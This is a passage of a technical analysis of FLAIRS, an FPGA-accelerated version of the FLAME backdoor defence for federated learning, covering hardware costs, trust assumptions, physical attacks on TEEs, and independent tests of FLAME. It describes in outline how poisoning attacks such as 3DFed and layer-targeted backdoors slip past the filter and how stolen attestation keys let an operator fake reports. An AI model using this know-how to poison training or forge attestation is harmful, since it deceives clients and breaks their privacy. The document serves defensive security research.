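Each FPGA in Amazon's current F2 servers has 16 GiB of high-bandwidth memory and 64 GiB of ordinary memory, about 86 GB in total, according to the AWS product page *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances*.

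| Update | Size of one | 10 clients | 50 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 model, 2.7 million parameters | 11 MB | 0.1 GB | 0.5 GB | 11 GB |
| Reddit model, 20 million parameters | 80 MB | 0.8 GB | 4 GB | 80 GB |
| Billion-parameter model | 4 GB | 40 GB | 200 GB | 4,000 GB |
| Adapters for a billion-parameter model | 31 MB | 0.3 GB | 1.6 GB | 31 GB |

One FPGA could hold 21 updates from the billion-parameter model, and the eight FPGAs in Amazon's largest F2 server could hold 171. The global model takes up some of this space, and FLAIRS needs up to twice as much memory if it keeps both the clients' models and the updates it calculates from them. Storing the numbers at 16 bits would halve the memory needed.

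FPGAs have no advantage in memory capacity. A single B200 GPU has 183 GB of usable memory, more than twice as much as one F2 FPGA has. The largest F2 server has 2,048 GiB of ordinary system memory, enough for about 550 updates. A protected virtual machine with that much memory could filter them without an FPGA.

The chain of stages is a more serious obstacle, because a 4 GB update is more than 80 times as large as the on-chip memory of an F1 FPGA. The circuit would instead have to process the updates in slices, as a program in a small SGX enclave can. With 50 clients, a slice containing 200,000 parameters from each update would take up 40 MB, and the circuit would need 5,000 slices. It would still read each update only once while computing the distances, and slicing would also reduce repeated reads for smaller models.

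If the running time grew in proportion to the size of the model, filtering and averaging billion-parameter updates would take about a minute and a half with ten clients and nine minutes with 50. Decrypting and re-encrypting the models would add about one minute and six minutes respectively. For ten clients, the total would be about two and a half minutes, compared with half an hour for filtering on secret shares with ABBR's projection and a day and a half without it. An FPGA could therefore save a group of this size a lot of time, but so could a protected processor or GPU.

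Clients often do not need to change the whole model. In low-rank adaptation, a common way of adjusting large models, they leave the original parameters unchanged and train small additional matrices called adapters. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix contains about 4.2 million numbers. An adapter can represent a change to it as the product of a 2,048 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 2,048 matrix, which together contain 32,768 numbers, or 128 times fewer. If the same reduction applied to the whole billion-parameter model, each client would send about 7.8 million numbers, or 31 MB.

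If clients sent only adapters, one FPGA could hold the updates of more than 2,000 clients. The CIFAR-10 times, scaled up, suggest that processing 50 clients' adapters would take about 4.4 seconds in FLAIRS, 7.6 seconds in plain software and 37 minutes in private FLAME. Adapters solve the memory problem for every kind of hardware, so they remove one reason for building a special circuit.

### Renting an FPGA

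Li and colleagues cite FPGA services from Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba as evidence that cloud FPGAs are widely available. Two of the three services have since changed. Amazon retired its F1 servers in 2025, according to an AWS blog post for genomics companies on moving to newer machines. It has replaced them with F2 servers, and in November 2025 AWS announced that it was extending F2 rental to Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada (*Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available*, 2025).

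Microsoft plans to retire the NP series, Azure's FPGA machines, on May 31, 2027, according to its documentation. It stopped selling one- and three-year reservations for them on April 2, 2026, advises customers not to deploy new ones, and recommends three series of GPU machines as replacements. A group that runs its aggregation server on Azure's FPGAs will have to move it before the retirement date.

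Renting FPGAs in the cloud costs little compared with a research team. Vantage's *f2.6xlarge*, a page on a cloud-price comparison site, lists an AWS F2 server with one FPGA at $1.98 an hour, or about $0.70 for spare capacity. The price per FPGA is the same for servers with two FPGAs ($3.96 an hour, according to Holori's *AWS f2.12xlarge Price*) and eight ($15.84 an hour, according to Holori's *f2.48xlarge*). A three-year commitment can cut these prices by more than half. On Azure, CloudPrice's *Standard_NP10s* lists one FPGA from $1,204.50 a month, or about $1.65 an hour.

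In the example with 50 phones, 1,000 rounds take about 84 hours. Renting one F2 FPGA for the whole time would cost about $166, although the circuit would be busy for only 25 minutes. Renting spare capacity instead would reduce the bill to about $58, but Amazon can reclaim the machine at short notice, and the clients would then have to attest a new one.

FLAIRS would not run on these servers without changes. Li and colleagues used a board whose chip combines an FPGA with an ARM processor, and the scheduler relies on that processor's TEE. On F2 servers, the FPGAs are separate from the AMD EPYC host processor, so the scheduler would need a TEE on the host and a secure way to check the FPGA from there.

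The clients would also need proof of which circuit is running, which cloud FPGA services do not provide as a standard feature. Zeitouni and colleagues explain that providers insist on checking a customer's design before generating the configuration file. Azure's "FPGA Attestation service" is one such check. According to Microsoft, it validates the design file and rejects, for example, circuits that connect to the card's network ports. Despite its name, the service protects the provider's equipment and does not give remote clients a signed report about the circuit.

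### Energy and development effort

Li and colleagues list low power consumption among the general advantages of FPGAs but give no energy measurements for FLAIRS. By a rough estimate, most of the energy saving, like most of the speed-up, would probably come from dropping two-party computation. The processors in the private FLAME tests are rated at 165 watts each. Over 1,000 rounds, two of them running for 766 seconds per round would use about 70 kWh, and one running plain FLAME for 2.62 seconds per round would use 0.12 kWh. An FPGA, assumed to draw 100 watts, would use 0.04 kWh over the same number of rounds.

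These estimates leave out the power the machines use while they wait. A server that draws only 20 watts during a five-minute wait uses about 40 times as much energy as the FPGA would use for the aggregation. An operator would therefore save more energy by sharing the machine with other work than by speeding up the filter.

Li and colleagues also do not report how long FLAIRS took to develop. They wrote the circuits in C++, which is easier than describing the hardware directly. AWS supports both approaches on F2 and includes the main development tools at no extra software charge. The developer still has to decide how to divide the work into stages, what to keep on the chip and how to keep the multipliers supplied with data. The aggregation times for the smart-home model show how much speed a working circuit can lose through such details.

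Changing the defence also takes more work on an FPGA. A developer can replace FLAME with another filter in a protected virtual machine by installing a different program, but a filter with different arithmetic needs a new circuit on an FPGA, and translating a large design into a configuration file often takes hours. The clients need a new fingerprint in both cases. Configuration files are specific to a chip, so developers who built circuits for F1 had to rebuild and retest them for F2. A program for ordinary processors usually runs on the next generation without changes.

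## Whom the clients must trust

FLAIRS protects clients from a server operator who changes the aggregation software, but not from one who opens the server and taps its memory. Private FLAME resists such tampering better, because each of its two servers holds only random-looking shares. In 2025, researchers with physical access and cheap equipment broke the main TEEs for server processors. Clients can still check what program a TEE is running, which is one clear advantage over Private FLAME, where they cannot check whether two companies are secretly pooling their shares.

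### What each approach asks clients to believe

The table lists what has to be true for a client's update to stay private.

| Approach | What clients must believe | What would expose their updates | What clients can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private FLAME, ABBR | Both servers follow the protocol and keep their shares apart | The operators pool their shares, or one departs from the protocol | Nothing |
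| ELSA, AlphaFL | At least one of the two servers is honest | The operators work together | Nothing, though an honest server can detect some cheating by the other |
| Lancelot | The key centre and the server do not work together | The server passes encrypted models to the key centre | Nothing |
| Virtual machine protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | The processor and the software inside the virtual machine are sound, and nobody tampers with the hardware | A flaw in either, or physical access | The software's fingerprint |
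| Confidential GPU | The same, and the GPU is sound too | The same, or a flaw in the GPU | The software's fingerprint and a report from the GPU |
| FLAIRS | AMD's chip, firmware and design tools are sound, the circuit and scheduler are safe, and nobody tampers with the hardware | A flaw in any of these, or physical access | The fingerprints of the scheduler and the circuit |
| FPGA behind a cloud provider's shell | The same as for FLAIRS, and the shell is honest unless encryption keeps the data from it | The same, or a dishonest shell | The circuit's fingerprint, if the cloud has a way to attest it |

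ELSA and AlphaFL require the least trust, but they check only the length of each update. To use FLAME's stronger filter, clients must trust either the hardware or two servers, both of which have to follow the rules.

### Whether FLAIRS resists a stronger attacker

Li and colleagues say that FLAIRS resists a stronger adversary than secure multi-party computation does, referring to protocols such as private FLAME. Attestation exposes a modified program or circuit, so the claim holds for an operator who cheats in software, as long as the TEE has no flaw the operator can exploit. Even then, the operator can withhold messages or replay a round.

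The claim does not hold for multi-party computation in general. ELSA, for example, keeps updates private even if one server breaks the protocol and colludes with malicious clients.

It also fails for physical attacks, which Li and colleagues exclude. Suppose a client's first parameter is 2, split modulo 100 into 71 for server A and 31 for server B. Someone who taps server A's memory learns only the 71, which reveals nothing about the parameter because it is equally likely whatever the parameter is. Server A's operator gains nothing from the tap because they already have access to that share. In FLAIRS, all the clients' updates are on one machine in readable form at some point, so someone who defeats that machine's protection gets the 2 and the rest of the updates.

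Using two servers protects only partly against physical attacks. An intruder who reaches both machines can combine the shares, but has to get into two buildings that belong to different companies to do so. An intruder who alters a server's program breaks the assumption that both servers follow the protocol.

The company that runs the aggregation may not have physical access to the server. If a group of hospitals rents a cloud machine, only the cloud provider's staff can open it. A physical attack would then require the aggregator and the cloud provider to work together, much like an attack on private FLAME, which also takes two parties. An aggregator that owns its server could carry out the attack alone.

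### Physical attacks on processor TEEs

Three sets of results in autumn 2025 showed how little a physical attack costs. All the attacks used a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

Battering RAM broke Intel SGX and AMD SEV with a device that cost less than 50 euros. Researchers at KU Leuven developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. According to KU Leuven, the attacker leaves no trace and needs only limited access to the server's motherboard, such as the access a maintenance worker has.

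WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the keys that SGX uses to sign attestation reports. They told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with these keys can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without SGX's protection. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a server's operator already has. On Intel machines, they extracted attestation keys from a processor with fully up-to-date status, which broke both SGX and TDX. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a program's signing keys from inside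 a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU programs without protection, by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer. Clients can therefore trust a confidential GPU only as far as they trust the processor that hosts it.

The stolen attestation keys are the most serious problem for federated learning. An operator with one of these keys could run a program that copies every update and still send clients a valid report with the expected fingerprint. The operator could buy a separate server, extract its key in private and use it to sign reports for the machine that does the aggregation, so guards at the data centre would not prevent the attack.

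### How Intel and AMD responded

Neither company treats these attacks as flaws it has to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. AMD gave the Battering RAM team the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025).

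Intel (2025) likewise says that the protection it promises does not cover the attacks, and that it published this limit in 2021. It recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both processor families as vulnerable to the newer attack, which it also places outside the promised protection. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

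Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) rejects this defence, arguing that such enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. In federated learning, excluding physical attacks is reasonable if a cloud provider with no interest in the updates houses the server, but makes little sense if the server belongs to the company that clients want protection from.

Clients can recover some protection by checking which machine sent a report. Chuang and colleagues describe verifying that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre, or accepting reports only from listed processors. Intel says that platform owners can identify the certificates of the machines they control. A phone app could then accept only processors that a named cloud provider has listed, so a key from the operator's own server would be useless. The clients would still have to trust the provider's staff.

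Attackers do not always need physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious cloud host defeats SEV-SNP through the motherboard's firmware. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to stop this attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes another flaw that a malicious host could exploit, for which the company has released mitigations. An operator's promise to use SEV-SNP therefore gives clients little assurance unless they also check that the machine has the latest security updates.

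### What bears on the chip in FLAIRS

According to AMD's product page, the board that Li and colleagues used carries a Versal Prime chip. The three memory attacks do not apply to it directly, because they target the memory encryption of Intel and AMD server processors. But the board's memory may be easier to tap. AMD's *DDR System Memory Controller* (2026), a page of the manual for this chip generation, lists error correction and parity checks among the controller's features and mentions no encryption.

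FLAIRS stores the clients' models encrypted in the board's memory, but Li and colleagues do not mention encrypting the updates that the circuit writes back there. If these updates are not encrypted, anyone who taps the memory can read them.

An encrypting layer like the one in ShEF would close this gap, though it might double the running time. Newer chips offer another solution. AMD says that the memory controllers in its Versal Premium Gen 2 series have encryption built in. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), AMD named tapped memory connections among the threats it designed the series to resist, and described counters that block the replay of old data. A new version of FLAIRS on one of these chips would start with much better memory protection than the 2023 prototype had.

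The Versal chip has also had a flaw that software could exploit. AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC* (2025) describes a missing check in the firmware that could give local software access to protected memory. AMD found the flaw itself, rated it 6.6 out of 10 and disclosed it in June 2025, but did not release a patch until February 27, 2026. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the server's software, so FLAIRS is supposed to resist this attack. Clients would need to know that the board has the patched firmware as well as the right circuit. AMD's *Incorrect Secure Flag Usage in Versal™ Adaptive SoC Arm® Trusted Firmware* (2025) describes a second, minor flaw in the chip's trusted ARM firmware, which it rates 1.0.

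Starbleed, the best-known attack on FPGAs, does not appear to affect Versal. It broke the encryption of configuration files on the 7-series and Virtex-6 chips of Xilinx, which AMD later bought. An attacker could read a file and change it, for example to add a hidden circuit. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) says that only replacing the chip removes the flaw, and that an attacker might eventually exploit it without physical access. Xilinx disputed this, telling customers that the only proven method needed close physical access, SecurityWeek reported. The discoverers thought the flaw very unlikely to occur in the company's latest chips. Later generations also encrypt their files differently, according to AMD's *Encryption and Authentication* (2023).

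A different flaw affected two of those later generations, UltraScale and UltraScale+. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) warns that chips that check a file's signature but do not require encryption could load any configuration without reporting an error. This matters more to federated learning than a leak of the design would, because clients need to know that the chip contains the right circuit, even if the circuit is not secret. The remedy in AMD's *Mitigation* (2024) is to set the chip to accept only encrypted files. The advisory does not cover Versal.

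In another attack, Chypnosis, researchers with physical access to a 7-series chip extracted data from its registers and internal memory. FLAIRS keeps whole updates in the same kinds of memory while it compares them. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, last revised in December 2025, lists Versal among the chips still being investigated for vulnerability to the attack. AMD suggests adding a circuit that detects the attack and clears the data. The researchers found that this worked, but AMD has not confirmed it.

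### Sharing a chip with an attacker

Circuits on the same FPGA share a power supply, so an attacker who controls one circuit can sometimes work out what another is computing from small changes in voltage. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) describes an experiment that recovered a complete AES key from a neighbouring circuit. Similar attacks worked between two FPGAs on one board, and against a processor on the same chip as the FPGA. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) reports an attack on an encryption circuit in one of Amazon's F1 servers. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gnad and colleagues recovered about half the bytes of an AES key in under three hours.

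These attacks can also recover data. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) reconstructed colour pictures that a neighbouring circuit was processing. This was a proof of concept in favourable conditions. The victim's circuit ran only the first layer of a neural network, and a machine-learning model filled in some of the detail. The countermeasure they tried reduced the victim's accuracy more than the attacker's.

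Etim and colleagues note that Amazon gives each FPGA to one customer at a time, so strangers cannot yet attack each other this way on its F1 and F2 servers. In federated learning, however, the possible attacker is the operator, who might put a voltage sensor next to the aggregation circuit. In FLAIRS, the processor that handles the clients' keys is on the same chip as the FPGA, so a sensor there might expose the keys as well as the updates. None of these experiments used a Versal chip, though. The simplest protection is to reserve the whole FPGA for aggregation and have clients attest everything on it. The operator could then add a sensor only by hiding it in the approved configuration.

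### What clients can and cannot verify

Two operators can pool their shares by copying a file. The clients would never know, because they would receive the same messages and the same global model as before. ELSA's checks would not detect it either, because they only catch a server that departs from the protocol, and the two servers could follow it and pool their shares afterwards. Clients have to rely on contracts, the law and the companies' reputations. Those safeguards have to last as long as the shares do, since a merger or a court order could bring old shares together years later.

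Clients can check an attestation report, and a phone can do so automatically before it sends anything. An operator could forge a report with a stolen key, but would first have to obtain one, and a list of approved processors makes that harder.

Which kind of trust is more reasonable depends on the clients. Ten hospitals could choose two among them to run the servers. Both would have a legal duty to protect patients' data, and the hospitals might well trust each other more than a chip. Phone users have no say in who runs the servers. The company behind the app would probably choose and pay the second operator, so that operator's independence would be doubtful. For phone users, attestation on a large cloud provider's machines is probably the better guarantee.

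### Who has to review the circuit

A fingerprint shows that the chip contains a particular configuration file, but not that the file is safe. Li and colleagues write that all clients can vet the configuration, which is unrealistic for phone users and for most hospitals. A specialist would have to do it for them, and would need to establish the following:

- The source code runs FLAME correctly and releases nothing except the new global model.
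- The configuration file comes from that source code. The reviewer can check this by building the file again and comparing fingerprints, but only if the design tools produce an identical file each time. The tools themselves could also add something harmful.
- The file contains no voltage sensors or other circuits for physical attacks. Scanners can search for known types, but might miss a new one.
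- The scheduler is safe. It decrypts every client's model, so a dishonest scheduler could leak the updates however good the circuit is.

On a cloud FPGA, the provider would have to take part in the review, because providers insist on generating the final configuration file themselves. If the file is encrypted, the operator could give the reviewers the key, since AMD says the key needs no special handling when the file's contents are not secret.

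The reviewers, who should not work for the operator, could then publish a list of approved fingerprints for the clients' software to check, as ShEF does for its Security Kernel. The app on the phone needs a review too, because the operator usually writes it. A dishonest operator could release an app that skips the attestation check or sends the training data somewhere else. Secret sharing has the same weakness, since a dishonest app could send both shares to one server.

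A protected virtual machine contains much more code than FLAIRS does, including a whole operating system. Takagi and Hasegawa argue for keeping the trusted code small because it is easier to verify. The FPGA has an advantage here, but far more people can review an ordinary program than a circuit.

### Combining TEEs with secret sharing

A more cautious design would run private FLAME or ABBR on two servers owned by different companies, each inside its own TEE. Neither operator could read its own shares, so the two could not pool them without first breaking both TEEs. Attestation would also show that both servers were running the agreed protocol, which is otherwise an assumption in private FLAME. Someone who broke only one TEE would find only random-looking shares.

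Using an Intel processor for one server and an AMD processor for the other would protect against a flaw in a single company's product. It would do less against physical attacks, since Chuang and colleagues used them to break both companies' processors. Protection against those attacks would come from keeping the servers in separate buildings under separate control.

The main drawback is speed, because the servers would again compute on shares. ABBR takes 133 seconds per round for 32 clients and ResNet-18. If the TEEs slowed it by a factor of 1.5, the highest overhead measured for TDX, a round would take about 200 seconds, and 1,000 rounds would take a little over two days. Private FLAME would take about six hours per round. Plain FLAME in a single TEE would need only about nine seconds, judging by its times for CIFAR-10. The combined design would therefore suit training across hospitals better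 than training for a phone keyboard. It would also take more work to review, because a two-party protocol is more complicated than a plain filter.

Letting a TEE generate the Beaver triples would save most of private FLAME's setup time but give up much of the added security. Anyone who broke that TEE would know the masks and could uncover every update, as in FLAIRS.

*DIST-FL* combines several TEEs for a different purpose, to stop a malicious operator from replaying rounds or leaving out clients. Its prototype uses Intel SGX and does not split the updates into shares. Any server that may have to lead a round must be able to decrypt the updates, so adding servers gives a physical attacker more machines to choose from. Takagi and Hasegawa add that running an agreement protocol inside TEEs increases the amount of code clients must trust, and that researchers have already found flaws in some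 of these systems.

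## Whether the accelerated defence stops backdoors

Li and colleagues measured how fast FLAIRS runs FLAME but assumed that FLAME protects against backdoors. In tests by its developers, FLAME cut the success rate of four backdoor attacks on an image model to 4% or less. Independent tests gave mixed results. When clients had very different data, one attack still worked on 92% of trigger inputs. Researchers have also found ways to get malicious updates past FLAME's filter. An operator may therefore have to replace FLAME within a few years, which is easier in ordinary software than in a custom circuit.

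### FLAME's own tests

Nguyen and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy, the share of trigger inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 and the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

| Attack | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, FLAME | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | Ordinary accuracy, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes updates look normal, then enlarges them | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
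| Splits the trigger among several clients | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Uses rare inputs as triggers | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| Keeps the malicious model close to the global one | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

The older rules Krum and FoolsGold left backdoor accuracy at 100% against the first attack. Nguyen and colleagues write that FLAME lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 0.4% in all experiments, but it fell by 5.0 and 3.7 percentage points in the last two rows.

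FLAME's three steps depend on one another. In a test on the smart-home model with 40 of 100 clients malicious, a small amount of noise on its own left backdoor accuracy at 100%. Ten times as much noise removed the backdoor but cut ordinary accuracy to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, the small amount of noise was enough to remove the backdoor, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 100%.

### What the filter rejects

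Nguyen and colleagues report the filter's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), but they define both unusually. TPR normally means the share of malicious updates that a filter catches. In their paper it is the share of rejected updates that are malicious, and TNR is the share of accepted updates that are honest. They say a TNR of 100% means that FLAME selected only honest models, which fits their definition but not the normal one.

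| Task | TPR | Rejected updates that were honest | TNR | Accepted updates that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 77.8% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 76.2% | 86.2% | 13.8% |
| IoT-Traffic | 59.5% | 40.5% | 100% | 0% |

For Reddit and IoT-Traffic, the filter caught every malicious update but also rejected many honest ones. For CIFAR-10, it did little better than rejecting clients at random, which would have given a TPR of about 20% because a fifth of the clients were malicious. The 0% backdoor accuracy on this task must therefore be due largely to clipping and noise. Nguyen and colleagues say that the filter only needs to remove the most harmful updates.

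The evaluation also included attackers who varied how much malicious data each client used, so that no clear gap separated malicious updates from honest ones. With 80 malicious clients out of 200, two thirds of the updates that FLAME accepted were malicious. The filter alone left backdoor accuracy at 100%, but the full defence reduced it to 0%. In a different test, with 40 malicious clients out of 100, the published rates are consistent with the filter rejecting all 40 malicious clients and two of the 60 honest ones.

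Private FLAME, which uses a simpler clustering algorithm, rejected all the malicious updates in the CIFAR-10 test. FLAIRS uses the original algorithm, so it would probably let some through.

### Honest clients with unusual data

An honest update can look malicious if the client's data are unusual. Suppose three clients send the purple-car updates (0.2, 0.1), (0.4, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.0). A fourth client is honest, but all its purple objects are birds, so it sends (0.1, −0.5). Its cosine distances from the others are 1.26, 0.57 and 0.80, while the first three are within 0.24 of one another. FLAME would reject the fourth client, just as it would reject an attacker who wanted purple cars labelled as birds.

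*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests FLAME against an ordinary backdoor attack on three image models. FLAME rejected most of the malicious updates, but also 25–33% of the honest ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such rejections slow training. With only honest clients, smart-home models needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds, and at most four, to reach 99% of their usual accuracy. This delay is small, but overall accuracy can stay high even when the model performs badly for a few clients. Suppose one of ten hospitals treats nearly all the patients with a rare disease, who make up 1% of the test cases. If FLAME rejects that hospital in every round, the model may misdiagnose all of these patients while its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

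An operator could check for this by measuring accuracy separately for each client. The attested program could also report to clients whether it accepted their updates, but attackers could use that information to improve their attacks.

### Independent tests

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough independent test, comparing nine defences, including FLAME, in *Breaking the Illusion*. They used 100 clients, 25 per round, and made 30% of them malicious. They used the attack that splits its trigger among several clients, because a defence that fails against this simple attack is unlikely to stop a more advanced one. They counted a defence as successful if it brought backdoor accuracy below 20% and lowered ordinary accuracy by no more than three percentage points.

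On CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped the backdoor in most settings. It failed when the clients had very different proportions of the ten classes, leaving backdoor accuracy at 91.87%. Ye and colleagues controlled these differences with a parameter, where smaller values mean larger differences. FLAME worked at 0.5, stopped working below about 0.4, and failed badly at 0.1.

The nine defences also failed in almost all cases on CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more pictures and more variety. Larger networks led to more failures too. Only two defences, neither of them FLAME, succeeded on a dataset of loan applications divided by US state, a split closer to how real organisations' data differ.

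Nguyen and colleagues had found that backdoor accuracy stayed at 0% however unevenly they divided the CIFAR-10 classes, even when the filter missed the malicious updates. But they used a different attack from Ye and colleagues and reported results for a single round late in training. Ye and colleagues' test is closer to what a deployed system would face because it followed the attack over many rounds, and one missed update can contaminate the model that every client starts from in the next round.

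Two papers that propose rival defences also tested FLAME. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) found that FLAME left backdoor accuracy at 79.17% in the default scenario. *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (2023) found that FLAME worked better on handwritten digits and Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's defence, so these results deserve less weight than those of Ye and colleagues, who did not propose a defence of their own. Zhang and colleagues did have a reason to tune FLAME well, because their own protocol runs it. In their tests, backdoors succeeded at most 4% of the time.

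Ye and colleagues are pessimistic about filtering in general. They argue that in the extreme case where each client has pictures of only one class, nobody can tell an honest client's labels from an attacker's. They still rank FLAME among the three best defences and recommend it when clients' data differ only mildly.

### Attacks designed to get past FLAME

In an extended version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues reply to two attacks whose developers claimed to have defeated FLAME. The first targeted models that learn from graphs, such as social networks. Its developers had implemented FLAME's clustering but not its clipping or noise. They corrected their claim after Nguyen and colleagues contacted them.

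The second attack, 3DFed, disguises malicious updates in several ways. Its developers reported backdoor accuracies of 99.89% on CIFAR-10 and 96% on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and Tiny-ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues argue that 3DFed was designed only to get around clipping. They repeated each experiment at least 50 times with the developers' code and measured much lower backdoor accuracies.

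| Dataset | Reported by 3DFed's developers | Found by Nguyen and colleagues | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.89% | 53.9%, or about 10% with longer-trained models | 10% |
| MNIST | 96% | 19–29% | 10% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 96% | about 0.6% | 0.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that FLAME defeats 3DFed on all three datasets. Their results support this for Tiny-ImageNet and for longer-trained CIFAR-10 models. But with the same starting model as in the 3DFed paper, the CIFAR-10 backdoor still worked more than half the time. The MNIST backdoor worked two to three times as often as guessing would, and it worked more often when the starting model had trained longer.

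The reply does not cover the attack by Zhuang and colleagues, which exploits a more basic weakness. They found that a backdoor often depends on only a few of a network's layers. An attacker can change only those layers and keep the rest of the update close to the honest average. FLAME computes one cosine distance over all the parameters, so the many normal layers hide the few malicious ones.

With 10% of clients malicious, FLAME accepted 93–100% of the malicious updates and 56–59% of the honest ones. These figures fit rounds with one malicious and nine honest clients, in which FLAME usually accepted six updates, the smallest group it allows. In such a round, the malicious update makes up a sixth of the average, compared with a tenth without filtering. Clipping and noise could still weaken the backdoor, but Zhuang and colleagues report that their attacks succeeded against seven leading defences.

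### What the finished model reveals

FLAME's noise is far too weak to protect the clients' privacy. Nguyen and colleagues choose the amount of noise with a formula from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the published result. The limit depends on a parameter called ε. Adding or removing one record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. FLAME uses an ε of 3,705 for images, 395 for smart-home devices and 4,191 for word prediction. For images, the guarantee sets practically no limit, because it permits a factor of about $10^{1609}$.

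In the formula, noise is inversely proportional to ε, so reducing ε to 1 would require 3,705 times as much noise for images, which would ruin the model. More moderate noise can also harm the model. In the CIFAR-10 tests, a defence that relied on clipping and stronger noise stopped the backdoor but reduced ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 78.9%.

Anyone who receives the finished model can search it for traces of the training data, for example by testing whether it is unusually confident about a particular patient's record. Attested hardware and secret sharing cannot prevent this, because they hide the updates but the finished model is still published. Averaging hides which client contributed what, but this gives little protection if the record itself identifies the patient or if the average includes only a few clients. With ten hospitals, FLAME may average as few as six updates.

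An operator who wanted real privacy could add stronger noise inside the TEE, but FLAIRS would also need a better source of randomness. It uses the Mersenne Twister, a standard generator for simulations that was not designed for secrecy. Someone who sees enough of its raw output can predict the rest and could subtract the noise.

### Changing the defence

FLAME appeared in 2021, and by 2023 researchers had published attacks that got past its filter, as well as rival defences. An operator who adopts any filter should therefore expect to change it, perhaps every year or two.

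To counter the attack on individual layers, for example, the server could compare the updates layer by layer, so that normal layers cannot hide a malicious one. This takes no more multiplications, because the server only has to keep a separate total for each layer instead of one for the whole update. In a GPU program, a developer could make this change in a few lines and test it within minutes. On an FPGA, an engineer would have to change the unit that adds up the products, make room for more results, run the clustering once per layer and build a new configuration file. If each build took four hours, 20 attempts would take 80 hours of computing. Engineers can catch many mistakes earlier by running the C++ code on an ordinary processor, but they still have to check that the finished circuit fits on the chip and runs at the required clock speed.

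Not every new defence needs a completely new circuit, because many filters share some of FLAME's steps.

| Defence | FLAIRS units it could reuse | What an engineer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, layer by layer | All, with changes | Separate totals for each layer |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | Preprocessor, dot products, averaging | A unit that ranks clients by distance |
| FreqFed, which compares updates after converting them to frequencies | Preprocessor, cosine distances, clustering, averaging | The conversion |
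| FLTrust, which compares each update with a trusted one | Preprocessor, one stage of the dot-product chain, averaging | A unit that weights the updates, and a trusted update from outside |
| FLShield, which checks how models respond to honest clients' data | Averaging | A way to run every client's model |

FreqFed and FLShield are the other two defences that Ye and colleagues recommend. FreqFed would suit FLAIRS, since it uses the same clustering algorithm as FLAME. FLShield would suit a GPU better, because it runs neural networks, which GPUs already do. FLShield may also send clients' models to other clients for testing, which would expose the models unless the testing took place inside a TEE.

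The speed of trusted hardware could be more useful for running several filters than for running one filter faster. On a protected processor, five filters as complex as plain FLAME would take about 20 seconds for 50 CIFAR-10 models, which is short compared with a five-minute round. An attacker would have to get past all five, but each extra filter might also reject more honest clients.

### Inspecting only part of each update

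A filter that needs less computation could make special hardware unnecessary. In *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues check only the biases in a network's last layer, which are the constants added to each class's score. Their CIFAR-10 model has ten of these among about 537,600 parameters. For each client, the server calculates the smallest and largest changes to the ten biases and two measures of how the changes are spread. It then rejects clients whose values are unusual compared with the other clients' values.

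With ten clients, one of them malicious, this had the following effects when the clients' data were similar.

| Dataset and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, partial inspection | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | Ordinary accuracy, partial inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
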